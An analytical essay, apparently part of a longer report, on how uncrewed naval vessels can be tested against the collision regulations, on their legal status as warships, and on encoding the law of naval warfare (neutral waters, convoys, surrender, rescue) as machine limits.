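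The laboratory trials in *Staying on Spec* show that even staged encounters are hard to control. Dietrich and colleagues used one starting arrangement for head-on encounters and another for crossings, and ran each ten times for every monitoring method. Small differences in the model ships' initial headings changed some encounters from one type to the other, so the number of head-on encounters in still water ranged from 6 to 12 instead of staying at 10. The monitor that used a single predicted track missed three of its six head-on encounters in still water, but none of them ended in a collision, so counting only collisions would not have revealed the misses.

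The newest naval trials are closer to service at sea. Naval Today's *HII's Watcher USV completes US Marine Corps test program* (2026) reported in August that the shipbuilder HII had finished a prototype programme for a small uncrewed vessel under the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Completing the programme does not mean the vessel passed a test of the collision regulations. In October, Seck's *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (2026) reported that one of the navy's drone boats had deployed for the first time. A deployment could provide months of unarranged encounters, which the trials lack, if the navy records them all and lets somebody outside the programme score them.

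### Two accidents off California

In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed in the water beyond. The boats came from two rival builders, Saronic and BlackSea, and Reuters obtained videos of the collision. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat as approaching from starboard at high speed.

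The breakdown left the stalled boat "not under command", so Rule 18 of the collision regulations required the moving boat to keep clear. Software that classified the encounter by angles alone would apply only Rule 15 and make the stalled boat give way, because the other boat was to starboard. Such an error may have played no part in this collision, and no reading of the regulations allows one boat to run into another that is lying still ahead of it.

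In another Navy test some weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. This is one anonymous account, and the Navy and both builders declined to comment. The Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. The pause suggests officials were worried about the software, but it does not establish what caused the accidents.

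If the account is right, clearer traffic rules would not have prevented either accident. The tests needed different rules, such as one that orders every nearby vessel to stop when one stalls, and one that requires a physical lock on the engine of any vessel under tow. A navy can write both precisely, and an examiner can check them without deciding what "early" or "substantial" means.

### The collision on Lake Erie

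In August 2024, a 45-foot motorboat ran into an uncrewed research vessel belonging to the US ocean agency NOAA on Lake Erie. The research vessel jammed in the motorboat's propeller pod and was damaged beyond repair. One person had a minor injury. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reported on the collision in October 2026.

The research vessel was less than 16 feet long, and only about a foot of its hull showed above the water. Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, reports that the radar and identification systems that pleasure boats in the area usually carry were unlikely to detect it. The vessel could not sound a warning. Its software returned it to a set position whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away, but could not assess traffic or avoid a collision. A remote pilot ashore was only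 passively monitoring it, so the investigators concluded that it effectively had no proper look-out.

The motorboat's driver made mistakes too. He never saw the research vessel, according to *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026). His radar mast was folded down, and he was not monitoring his radio or chart display.

The look-out duty in Rule 5 was clear enough in this case. The vessel could not detect traffic and its pilot was not actively watching for it, which breaches the rule on any reading. But NOAA had no working procedure for meeting the duty, such as requiring the pilot to check a camera at set intervals and to move the vessel when a boat came within a certain distance. The NTSB now wants NOAA to base its monitoring of each vessel on what that vessel can do for itself.

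The NTSB also wants NOAA to test whether other boaters can detect its vessels. That requirement would be awkward for a navy, because the usefulness of a patrol vessel with a low hull and a weak radar echo depends on others not finding it. Such a vessel cannot rely on others to give way, even when it is the stand-on vessel. Its specification should probably require it to keep clear of all traffic before a risk of collision arises, while it is still free to alter course.

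### The crewed destroyers of 2017

Human crews have also failed at simple encounters. In June 2017, the US destyroyer Fitzgerald, the give-way vessel in a crossing, collided with the container ship ACX Crystal off Japan, and seven sailors died. gCaptain's *NTSB Issues Safety Recommendations in USS Fitzgerald Collision Investigation* gives the probable cause as the bridge team's failure to take early and substantial action, which Rule 16 requires in almost the same words. Software that tracked the container ship correctly should be good at avoiding this kind of mistake, because it would not fail to apply the give-way rule.

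Two months later, the destroyer John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore, and ten sailors died. While moving control of the steering and engines between consoles, the crew came to believe they had lost steering, and the ship turned into the tanker's path. This accident has more in common with the ones off California, because the people on the bridge did not understand what the control system was doing.

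| Accident | Main failure | Was the meaning of a traffic rule in doubt? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald, 2017 | The crew did not act on a clear duty to give way | No |
| John S. McCain, 2017 | The crew lost track of which console controlled the ship | No |
| Lake Erie, 2024 | Nobody kept an adequate look-out on either vessel | No |
| California, stalled boat, 2025 | Software, communications and human error, by one account | Probably not |
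| California, boat under tow, 2025 | Software, communications and human error, by one account | No |

None of these accidents seems to have been caused by an ambiguous word. A navy with limited money should therefore probably spend it first on detection, links between systems and drills for breakdowns. But five accidents are a small sample, and uncrewed vessels have spent little time in places where ambiguity causes trouble, such as the channel entrance where the Ever Smart and the Alexandra 1 collided.

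The accidents also do not show whether crews or software collide more often. Comparing the two would require knowing how many encounters each had handled safely in similar traffic.

### Who reports, and against what test

The published record probably makes uncrewed vessels look better than they are. Leidos announced its own successes, but the collision off California became public only because people gave Reuters the videos. The NTSB's work on Lake Erie is more trustworthy because it neither built nor operated the vessel. The NTSB also led the federal investigation of the Fitzgerald collision, so outsiders can investigate a warship, at least after a serious accident with a civilian ship.

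Such an investigator still has no agreed test to apply. The NTSB found no industry-wide standard for the visibility, collision avoidance and navigational safety of uncrewed vessels in US waters, and asked the U.S. Coast Guard to write one and put it into federal regulations. The Coast Guard drafted guidance on autonomous vessels in September 2020 and had begun an internal instruction by July 2021, but had published neither by the time of the NTSB's report.

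A navy could make its results more useful without waiting for the Coast Guard. For each trial, it could publish the number of encounters of each type, how many other vessels were involved, how often a person took over and who judged the outcome. These totals would reveal little about what the vessel's sensors can detect. Because the full tracks would reveal more, the navy could give them in confidence to an examiner, who could score them under more than one set of thresholds.

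## Whether an uncrewed vessel can be a warship

The collision regulations apply the same steering rules to a warship and a tanker, so an examiner can score an encounter under them without knowing whose vessel it is. But much of the rest of a naval specification depends on the vessel's legal status. Only warships have belligerent rights, the wartime powers to attack, search, capture and blockade. Status also affects a vessel's immunity from foreign authorities and its right to cross foreign waters. If the patrol vessel meets an enemy cargo ship, whether it may order that ship to stop depends on the patrol vessel's own status, which its software cannot determine from sensor data.

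Article 29 of UNCLOS defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and bears external marks of its nationality. The ship must also be under the command of a commissioned officer whose name appears in the service list, and "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, concluded that uncrewed systems could not be warships under the law at the time. Several naval lawyers and the U.S. Navy have since taken the opposite view.

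### Article 29, condition by condition

To be a warship, a vessel must first be a ship, a word that UNCLOS does not define. Under Article 94, a state must ensure that each ship flying its flag has a qualified master and officers and a suitable crew. Schmitt and Goddard inferred that the convention seems to assume people aboard, though they thought a firm conclusion would be premature. *The Unresolved Legal Status of Maritime Drones* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school, reads the article as simply requiring a crew. Imura, a legal adviser to the Japanese navy, reads it in *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* as part of a wider duty to ensure safety at sea, which a state can fulfil without putting anyone aboard.

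The restrictive view has lost the most support on whether uncrewed craft can be ships. Five English-speaking states treat them as ships in at least some situations, and the MASS Code allows a ship's master to work ashore. Even *From technology to law*, which denies that uncrewed craft can be warships, accepts that they can be ships.

Schmitt and Goddard saw no difficulty with the conditions on ownership and marks. A navy can own the vessel and paint its flag on the hull, as Imura suggests for underwater craft. Article 29 sets no minimum size for the marks, so a low patrol vessel could comply even if other crews can recognise its ensign only from nearby.

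Command is more contentious. The commanding officer must hold a commission and appear in the service list, so the software cannot be named as commander. Schmitt and Goddard thought one would have to stretch the idea of command to cover remote control. *From technology to law* disagrees, because neither ordinary usage nor military doctrine requires commanders to be in the same place as the people or equipment they command.

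Writers who accept remote command disagree about full autonomy. *From technology to law* assumes that whoever makes the decisions is in command, so a fully autonomous vessel's software would need a commission. Imura also excludes such vessels from warship status, because a commander must be aware of the operations under his command and may be unable to foresee what the software will do. The second edition of the Newport Manual is more permissive. Kraska explained for the Lieber Institute that a vessel that "operates independently of human decision-making" may still have a commanding officer and a crew, on another ship or ashore. On this view, the commander is the person the state has made answerable for the vessel, even if she does not choose its manoeuvres.

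This disagreement affects any navy whose vessels might lose their data link. Taken literally, Imura's test would end a vessel's warship status whenever the signal dropped and restore it when the signal returned. Letting status depend on the standing chain of command seems more workable. The specification could then require the vessel to suspend attacks, searches and captures until the officer is back in contact.

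The two sides disagree most about the crew. Schmitt and Goddard relied on the plain meaning of "manned", which excludes a vessel with nobody aboard. *From technology to law* likewise treats physical presence as decisive. Supporters of the broad reading point to the history of the definition. Governments used to license private ships, called privateers, to attack enemy trade, and the crews often included criminals. The Paris Declaration of 1856 banned privateering. A 1907 Hague convention on converting merchant ships into warships required a commissioned officer and a disciplined crew, and Article 29 repeats those conditions. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, who helped write the Newport Manual, argues in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024) that the definition is therefore about discipline, and sailors at a console ashore are under the same discipline as sailors at sea.

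The history is good evidence of why the condition exists. But the drafters took a crew aboard for granted, so they never had to decide whether discipline alone would be enough. The restrictive reading also has an odd consequence. *From technology to law* accepts that a vessel can be a warship if the only people aboard operate its guns, so a few gunners with no say in where it goes could determine its status. RSIS's more practical reason for caution is that reserving wartime rights for warships makes it clear who is accountable and helps prevent mistaken attacks on civilian vessels. A navy could meet much of that concern by marking an uncrewed vessel clearly and naming its commander.

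### What governments and manuals have adopted

The United States has the clearest official position, and has changed it. Its 2007 handbook called uncrewed systems "other naval craft". In the 2022 edition, the U.S. Navy states that a warship's commanding officer and crew do not have to be aboard. It may designate an uncrewed system as a "USS", the prefix of its commissioned ships, if an officer commands it and a disciplined crew operates it remotely. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, by the Chinese think tank SCSPI, calls this the "most egregious example" of attempts in the handbook to make international law unilaterally. Beijing's official position may differ.

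Other governments have committed themselves to less. Australia's classification manual puts remote and autonomous systems among "naval vessels", a wider category than warships. In September, *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026) reported that the British defence minister Luke Pollard had told Parliament that work on regulating and classifying uncrewed surface vessels was continuing. In December 2025, Marine Technology News found no settled legal position and expected states to shape one through their use of these vessels. Customary law requires general agreement, and one navy's handbook falls well short of that.

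The experts who write manuals are also divided. A group began updating the San Remo Manual in 2019, and Heintschel von Heinegg recalls considerable opposition among its members to counting some uncrewed systems as warships. Several members, unhappy with the slow pace and the limits on changing the old rules, left to write the Newport Manual. Its 2023 edition recognised every state's right to designate an uncrewed system as a warship. The manual's authors come from several countries, but its support for the American position is not fully independent, because the US Naval War College's Stockton Center publishes it and is also responsible for reviewing the U.S. Navy's handbook.

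The San Remo update is still under way. According to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual update process launched at the Institute*, experts met in September 2025 to begin a new phase of the work. The institute does not appear to have published a new edition since.

### A civilian aboard and an officer ashore

In late 2023, four prototype US Navy vessels, Ranger, Mariner, Sea Hunter and Sea Hawk, spent several months in the Western Pacific. Operators controlled them from a centre in California and from another navy ship. Ranger and Mariner also carried civilian crews, who were under orders to observe and to interfere only if absolutely necessary. In *The Warship's Remote Operator*, Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024), two US Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity, asked who was in command of such a vessel.

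A naval ship with a civilian master is normally an auxiliary, which supports warships but may not attack. If the civilian can overrule an officer ashore, this weakens the argument that the officer is the real commander, particularly over the use of force, and that the civilian is only an observer. News reports describe a large red button on the navy's vessels that stops the ship and gives the person aboard manual control within seconds. Cheema and Sarandinaki think this makes it harder to argue that the remote officer is in full control. The traditional way to make such a vessel a warship is to commission it and replace the civilian captain with a commissioned officer. They write that it may take part in hostilities only after this is done.

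A specification could treat this as a change of mode. While a civilian master is aboard, the weapons stay locked and the vessel has only an auxiliary's permissions. An officer ashore can switch it to warship mode after the civilian has left and the navy has commissioned the vessel. The MASS Code gives a merchant ship's master a similar override, but using it doesn't affect belligerent rights because a merchant ship has none.

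Cheema and Sarandinaki do not think remote control or a red button lets anyone escape responsibility. People decide to build the vessel, set its limits and send it out, and the state answers for those decisions. They see this as a reason to classify uncrewed military vessels as warships, because the state then accepts a warship's duties along with its rights.

### Auxiliaries, government ships and equipment

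Many naval tasks do not require a warship. In peacetime, UNCLOS allows warships to seize pirate ships, board certain suspicious vessels and pursue offenders out of coastal waters. Schmitt and Goddard point out that the convention gives the same powers to other ships that are clearly marked as on government service and authorised for the task. Government ships on non-commercial service also have practically the same immunity as warships.

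In wartime, auxiliaries may refuel and resupply warships. Under the 2025 Newport Manual, they may also provide sensor or weather information, as long as they do not help command or control the attack. An uncrewed auxiliary could therefore send a warship its radar picture of the area, but guiding the warship's missile onto a target would probably go beyond what the manual allows. A programmer could disable missile guidance, although it may be hard to say when a stream of radar data becomes guidance.

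An uncrewed vessel can also serve as equipment of a crewed warship. Schmitt and Goddard compare it to the inflatable boat that carries a boarding team, because the warship exercises the legal right in both cases. The craft could inspect the hull of a merchant ship that the warship has stopped, or watch part of a blockade line and report any ship that tries to pass. The warship must actually control what the craft does, but Schmitt and Goddard do not specify how far the craft may be from the warship or how much communication delay is acceptable.

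The limits on the parent ship also apply to the craft. A warship may not launch devices during innocent passage, so the craft must stay aboard. In an international strait, where ships may travel in their normal mode, the warship may deploy the craft for its own security, as it would a helicopter.

The best-known dispute over such equipment began on 15 December 2016, when Chinese forces seized an underwater drone operated by the American government ship USNS Bowditch about 50 nautical miles off the Philippines. The Pentagon said the drone collected data such as salinity, water temperature and the speed of sound, and called it a "sovereign immune vessel". China returned the drone five days later.

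The American claim did not depend on the drone being a warship, or arguably even a vessel. Under Germany's naval manual, an uncrewed system has immunity if the ship that controls it does. The United States claims immunity for any such craft used only for non-commercial government work, whatever ship launched it. Schmitt and Goddard thought this claim was sound because state property is generally immune. China's return of the drone does not show which of these theories, if any, China accepted. The difference matters for a vessel controlled from shore, because it has no controlling ship from which to derive immunity under the German rule.

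### Ukraine's attack craft

Ukraine has said little about the legal status of its uncrewed craft. It usually calls its Magura craft "naval drones", "maritime strike drones" or "weapons". *From technology to law* found no public evidence that Ukraine had classified any of them as warships or even registered them as ships.

The 2025 edition of *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* classes Ukraine's and Russia's remotely controlled, explosive-laden, expendable craft as weapons. *From technology to law* objects that Article 29 does not mention whether a craft is expendable. RSIS doubts that the craft meet the legal requirements for either ships or weapons.

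The Newport classification makes sense for a craft that blows itself up against a hull, because it works much like a torpedo. It is less convincing for the Magura craft that reportedly shot down a helicopter and a fighter jet, because they are very unlikely to have done so by ramming. Cheema and Sarandinaki regard uncrewed surface vessels as platforms that carry weapons, which fits both these Magura craft and armed patrol vessels better than the Newport classification does.

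Ukraine's attacks with uncrewed vessels are weak evidence that such vessels can have a warship's rights, since a state may also attack with a missile or torpedo, which has no such rights. A better test would be an uncrewed vessel ordering a neutral merchant ship to stop for a search, because the neutral state would then have to accept the order or protest.

In November 2026, seven Ukrainian naval drones sank the Russian corvette Merkury in the Libyan port of Benghazi, more than 1,000 miles from the front line (Cook, 2026, *How Ukraine destroyed Russian warship from 1,000 miles away*). Schmitt and McLaughlin (2026), in *Sinking a Warship in a Neutral Port*, concluded that the attack most likely violated the law of neutrality, as would an attack anywhere else in Libya's territorial sea. The attack's legality probably does not depend on whether the drones were warships, because the law of neutrality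 restricts hostile acts in neutral waters whether a warship or a weapon carries them out. A navy can therefore program its vessels not to attack in neutral waters without first deciding whether they are warships or weapons.

A vessel classed as a weapon also has no right of innocent passage, so a coastal state could treat its presence in the territorial sea as a violation of sovereignty. An attack on a warship may count as an armed attack, which entitles the warship's state to use force in self-defence, but *From technology to law* argues that an attack on a weapon would not by itself count as an armed attack.

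*From technology to law* also proposes that uncrewed craft should become harmless within an hour of losing contact, by analogy with the 1907 rule for drifting mines. The proposal is for future law, but it would be easy to put into a specification. A patrol vessel could lock its gun after 60 minutes without a link, while its steering software continued to follow the collision regulations.

### What a specification may permit

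The table assumes that the vessel has the status in question and that its orders and the rules on targets allow the action.

| Status | Attack in wartime | Search, capture and blockade | Immunity in peacetime | Foreign territorial sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Innocent passage |
| Auxiliary or other government ship | No | No | Yes, on non-commercial service | Innocent passage |
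| Equipment of a crewed warship | Yes, under the warship's control | Only to assist the warship | Yes, through the warship or as state property | Must stay aboard during innocent passage |
| Weapon operating alone | Yes, as the state's weapon | No | Disputed | No right to enter |

Even an uncrewed vessel that counts as a warship could not carry out a full search by itself, because someone has to board the merchant ship and examine its papers and cargo. The specification could let the uncrewed vessel order the merchant ship to stop and then wait for a boarding team.

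A navy can avoid several of the disputes by marking the vessel, commissioning it and naming one officer as its commander. It can also staff the control centre with service members, since a crew made up only of contractors would not be under military discipline. The officers on watch can change every few hours while the commander stays the same, as on a crewed ship. If the centre logs each change of watch and each loss of contact, an examiner can check who was responsible for the vessel at any moment.

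None of this answers the objection that the crew must be aboard. To satisfy the restrictive reading, a navy would have to put sailors aboard or keep a crewed warship in control of the vessel. A cautious specification would permit only what both readings allow. For example, the vessel could follow a suspicious merchant ship and send back pictures, while a crewed warship gave the order to stop. A government that accepts the American reading could let the vessel give that order itself. It should make that choice openly and before the patrol, because the owner of a captured neutral ship could argue in court that the vessel had no right to capture it.

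## Turning the law of attack at sea into machine limits

Even a commissioned vessel with an officer in command may attack only certain targets, in certain places and with certain precautions. Some of these limits depend on facts a navigation system already has, such as position and time. Others call for a life raft, a radio watch or a plan made before the vessel sails. A few require someone to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, which sensors cannot do.

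| Rule | What the vessel would have to know | How a specification can handle it |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks in or from neutral waters | Its own position, the target's, and which states are neutral | Limit of place |
| Enemy warships and auxiliaries are targets | Whether the ship belongs to the enemy's navy | Limit by class of ship |
| Hospital ships and similar vessels are exempt | The ship's class, and any promise of safe passage | Limit by class of ship |
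| Stray mines and torpedoes must become harmless | How long ago control ended, or whether the weapon missed | Limit of time |
| Rescue after an engagement | Where survivors may be, and who can reach them | Equipment and planning |
| Safety of those aboard before sinking a captured ship | Whether everyone has left for a safe place | Equipment and planning |
| Precautions before an attack | What else it could find out, and what other means it has | Mostly equipment and planning |
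| No attack on a ship that surrenders | Whether a signal is a genuine offer | Equipment, then judgement |
| Merchant ships are civilian unless they help the enemy's military action | What the ship is doing, and for whom | Judgement, with a ban as the default |
| Proportionality | The expected civilian harm and the value of the attack | Judgement |

### Place, time and class of ship

Limits on location are the easiest to code. Under the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), warring states may not attack, capture, search or lay mines in a neutral state's territorial sea or internal waters. They also may not launch attacks from those waters on targets outside them. The software therefore has to check that both the vessel and its target are outside neutral waters, and that the target will still be outside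 them when the weapon arrives. A ship two miles outside the boundary and heading for it at 18 knots would cross it in less than seven minutes.

People still have to tell the software which states are neutral. During the 2026 war with Iran, Oman's ruler said his country was neutral, although Iran had struck Omani territory. Just Security's *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues* notes that such a claim does not settle the matter if the two states are in fact fighting. If Oman had become a party to the war, its half of the Strait of Hormuz was no longer closed to attacks. A legal judgement made ashore can therefore change, from one day to the next, whether attacks are permitted at the same coordinates.

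The San Remo Manual makes an exception when a neutral state fails to stop one side from misusing its waters. The other side may then use force there, but only after giving the neutral state notice and reasonable time to act, against a serious and immediate threat, and with no workable alternative. A specification can leave this exception out, since it may always be stricter than the law. The manual also limits a warring state's warship to 24 hours in neutral waters, except in straits or when damage or weather delays it, and a timer can enforce most of this rule.

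The next limit is the class of ship. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Lawyers have settled in advance that enemy warships and auxiliaries meet both conditions. *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* counts them as military objectives by nature, "whether manned or unmanned", and treats the advantage of sinking a warship as self-evident.

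On 4 March 2026, an American submarine sank the Iranian frigate Dena about 20 nautical miles off Sri Lanka. Iran protested that the frigate was unarmed and on its way home from a ceremonial visit. According to Just Security's *Sinking Iran's Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare*, neither point mattered, because a warship outside neutral waters is a lawful target whatever it is doing. Software that applied this rule would only have to identify the ship, without interpreting its behaviour.

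The law requires positive identification but sets no level of confidence, and the right level depends on the traffic. Suppose a program recognises 99% of enemy warships and mistakes 1% of merchant ships for warships. In waters with one enemy warship for every hundred merchant ships, it would flag on average 0.99 warships and one merchant ship, so about half the ships it flagged would be civilian. To reduce that share to 1%, it could mistake only one merchant ship in 10,000. If a navy tested the program in an area with as many warships as merchant ships, only 1% of the flagged ships would be civilian, and the navy might wrongly expect the same in a busy strait. The specification should therefore state the waters for which the navy approved the program, much as the MASS Code's operational envelope does for navigation.

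Vessels exempt from attack include hospital ships, coastal rescue craft, liners carrying only civilians, small coastal fishing boats and life rafts. They lose their protection if, for example, they stop doing their innocent work or refuse inspection, and even then an attack is a last resort. A programmer can code the exemption as an absolute ban and let a commander decide whether a vessel has lost it. Sensors cannot detect some exemptions, such as when two enemies agree to let a particular ship pass safely. The Lieber Institute notes that the Newport Manual cites the negligent sinking of one such ship, the Awa Maru. The autonomous vessel needs a current list of these agreements, which starts to go out of date if the vessel loses its data link.

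### When a merchant ship becomes a target

Merchant ships are civilian objects by default. The Just Security Q&A describes increasingly severe measures against them, starting with a search. Capture comes next, and a court may then transfer ownership to the captor. A captor that cannot bring the ship into port may sometimes sink it. An attack is generally the last option.

An enemy merchant ship may be captured because of its flag alone. A neutral one may be captured only for reasons such as breaching a blockade or carrying contraband, meaning goods for the enemy's war effort. Either ship may be attacked only if it does something that makes it a military objective, such as laying mines, passing on tactical intelligence, acting as an auxiliary or actively resisting a search. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, question how an autonomous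 system would determine such things.

A camera can record that a ship refused to stop, but not what the crew is reporting by radio or whether a gun on deck is more than self-defence requires. The experts who drafted the San Remo Manual had most difficulty with some of the same points. *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (Doswald-Beck, 1995), the published explanation of the text, records that being armed and being part of the enemy's war effort were among the grounds for attack that needed thorough discussion. It does not single out refusing to stop, resisting search or sailing in an enemy convoy. A machine would therefore be best at applying the grounds on which lawyers disagreed least.

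Governments still disagree about whether ships that help fund a war are military objectives. The United States argues that an object can be a military objective if it sustains the enemy's ability to fight, which could include a tanker carrying oil for export. The Just Security Q&A supports the traditional view that earning money is too remote from military action to qualify. Kraska's 2023 Defense One article, *Navies don't agree on naval-warfare law*, gives oil tankers as an example of reasonable disagreement between maritime powers. Two allied navies could therefore need the same software to give opposite answers from the same sensor data. Each government should make that choice itself instead of accepting a supplier's default setting.

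Even a merchant ship's nationality can be hard to establish. Large ships must broadcast their identity by transponder, and Just Security argues that this makes neutrality more transparent than ever. But ships can switch their transponders off, and The War Zone's *Trump's Plan To Escort Ships Through Strait Of Hormuz* reported that some appeared to be doing so in the strait to reduce their risk of becoming targets. A rule that treated a missing signal as suspicious would count against crews who were trying to protect themselves.

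A merchant ship's flag may also mislead. Under the law of naval warfare, an enemy flag proves that the ship is an enemy ship, but a neutral flag does not prove that it is neutral, because the enemy may own or control it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Beyond the Blockaded Area* describes tankers, often with complicated ownership, that carried Iranian oil under neutral flags. Analysts need company records to work out who owns a tanker, and an autonomous vessel could use their findings but not produce them at sea.

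### A merchant ship under enemy escort

Suppose the patrol vessel's state is at war, and the vessel detects an enemy frigate on the high seas with four merchant ships behind it. The last ship flies a neutral flag and carries grain. The patrol vessel could not attack the grain ship if it were alone, but sailing in an enemy convoy may make it a lawful target.

The Just Security Q&A explains that the escorting warships primarily determine which side a convoy belongs to. Merchant ships under enemy escort are military objectives because they take part in the convoy, and an attacker need not try to capture them first. This applies to neutral ships too, although the U.S. Navy's handbook mentions only enemy merchant ships. Natalie Klein, a law professor at UNSW in Australia, likewise warns that Iran may lawfully attack a cargo ship under American escort. One reason for the rule is that nobody can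 stop and search an escorted merchant ship without first fighting its escort.

Opinio Juris' *The Use of Convoys and the Risk of Having Convoys* (2026) gives a more cautious reading of the San Remo Manual, in which enemy escort is evidence that a ship is a military objective, but an enemy merchant ship must still meet the general definition of one. On that reading, someone would also have to ask whether sinking the ship would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances.

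If escort alone is enough, the grain ship's status depends on these facts:

- The two states are at war, and the frigate belongs to the enemy or to a state fighting on its side.
- The grain ship and the patrol vessel are both outside neutral waters.
- The grain ship is sailing under the frigate's escort, and is still doing so at the moment of attack.

The flag, the cargo and the transponder signal do not change the answer. Sensors can help establish most of these facts, but escort is difficult to establish because the law sets no distance within which ships count as a convoy. A frigate and a slow merchant ship might follow the same traffic lane for an hour without having anything to do with each other. Keeping formation all day and turning together would be good evidence of a convoy, and a published sailing plan would be better evidence.

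The last condition also needs care, because an enemy merchant ship is open to attack only while it qualifies as a military objective. The same should apply to the grain ship. If its engine fails and the convoy leaves it 20 miles behind, the reason for attacking it no longer exists. If a programmer borrowed the logic of the overtaking rule, so that a ship once marked as part of a convoy stayed marked, the patrol vessel's software would endanger civilians.

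Changing the escort can change the result.

| Escort | Position of the neutral grain ship |
|---|---|
| Enemy warships | Open to attack, or on the cautious reading probably so |
| Enemy and neutral warships together | The same, and the neutral escort's state joins the war |
| Neutral warships of the grain ship's own flag | Exempt from search if the escort gives certain assurances |
| Neutral warships of another flag, with no agreement between the states | No attack, but manuals differ on whether a warship may search it |

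A cautious specification would require the vessel to report the convoy, list the evidence that it is under escort and wait for a commander's decision. An examiner could then check each fact separately, including how recently the vessel had confirmed it. The commander would still have to consider who else might be hurt. According to Just Security, the law is unsettled on whether passengers aboard a merchant ship that has become a military objective count in that assessment.

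### Surrender, rescue and the sinking of captured ships

An attacker may fire on an enemy warship without first warning it or inviting it to surrender. But it must not attack a ship that clearly and in good faith offers to surrender in time, for example by lowering its flag, raising a white flag or taking to the lifeboats. An autonomous vessel therefore needs cameras and a radio watch that can detect such signals, and a way to suspend an attack. Good faith is harder to detect, so a specification could have the vessel hold fire at any apparent sign of surrender and call a person, subject to the rules on self-defence. The specification also needs to cover what happens after a surrender, because a vessel with nobody aboard cannot take prisoners into custody.

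After an engagement, Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the warring states to "take all possible measures" without delay to find and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. The Dena reportedly sank within two or three minutes. By most accounts it had a crew of at least 130. Sri Lankan rescuers saved 32 people and recovered more than 80 bodies. Most public reports do not indicate that the submarine called for help.

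Just Security concludes that the United States probably did not breach Article 18 even if the submarine stayed silent, because the Dena had sent its own distress call and rescuers arrived within the hour. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, is more cautious in ClickOrlando's *The US attack on an Iranian warship did not violate international law* (2026), saying that the lawfulness of the attack is "only the start of the analysis". The disagreement is partly about facts the navy has not published, so a log of what the attacker knew and sent would help settle it.

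A submarine has two recognised excuses for not rescuing people itself: it has little room, and it may have to stay hidden. In its 2017 commentary on the convention, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that these can limit what is possible, but adds that a submarine may be able to leave rafts, food or water, and to alert others once it has moved away.

Some of these excuses are weaker for an uncrewed surface vessel, because it has no crew to endanger and might have room for rafts. The rule binds the state and not merely the ship that fired, so it is better read as requiring a navy to plan the rescue before it sends out a vessel that cannot carry one out. Otherwise, a navy could argue that a vessel built without rafts can do nothing more, and the builder could reduce the duty by leaving them out. The specification could require the vessel to record where the target sank,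 release any rafts it carries and transmit the position by a set deadline. If a commander delays the message for military reasons, the log should record the commander's name and the reason.

The rules on sinking captured merchant ships are even more demanding. The 1936 London Protocol required warships, including submarines, to put a merchant ship's passengers and crew in safety before sinking it. During the Second World War, the German admiral Karl Dönitz ordered his submarines to stop rescuing survivors, and the Nuremberg tribunal held that the order violated the protocol. The tribunal did not count these breaches in his sentence, because British and American submarines had done much the same.

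Before sinking a captured ship, the captor must secure the ship's papers, which the prize court will need. An uncrewed vessel can hardly collect papers or check that a ship is empty, so its specification should forbid it to sink a captured ship on its own. Governments disagree about whether sinking a captured neutral ship is ever lawful. The United States allows it in some cases and Britain does not.

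The precautions required before an attack also depend partly on equipment. Those who plan or carry out an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose means that keep civilian harm low. Schmitt and Goddard describe using uncrewed craft to make the first approach to a suspicious ship. Since no sailors are at risk, a closer look may be feasible where a crewed ship would have to keep its distance. Commanders who have uncrewed craft may therefore have to meet a higher standard.

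### Mines and torpedoes as a precedent

States have written limits on machines into the law of naval warfare before. They adopted the Eighth Hague Convention in 1907, after naval mines endangered merchant shipping in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. It requires torpedoes to become harmless if they miss, anchored mines as soon as they break loose, and unanchored mines within an hour after their user loses control of them.

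These limits need no judgement from the weapon, and an examiner can test them on a bench. They suit uncrewed vessels less well. A mine drifting on a two-knot current moves two nautical miles in an hour, but a patrol vessel making 12 knots covers 12, the full width of a territorial sea. *From technology to law* proposes that uncrewed craft become harmless within an hour of losing contact, which would therefore expose far more traffic to danger than the original 1907 rule did. A shorter time limit, or an additional limit on distance, would be closer to that rule's purpose.

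It may also be unclear when the rule on torpedoes applies. Nasu and Letts think designers' intentions will probably decide whether a craft counts as a torpedo, so a craft built for one attack would count and a reusable one would not. But they add that a reusable craft can still endanger innocent ships, so the purpose of the rule might cover it. They also doubt whether anyone could say when a craft that steers itself has missed its target or finished its run. A specification can define that moment, for example as when a set time runs out or the craft reaches the edge of a set area.

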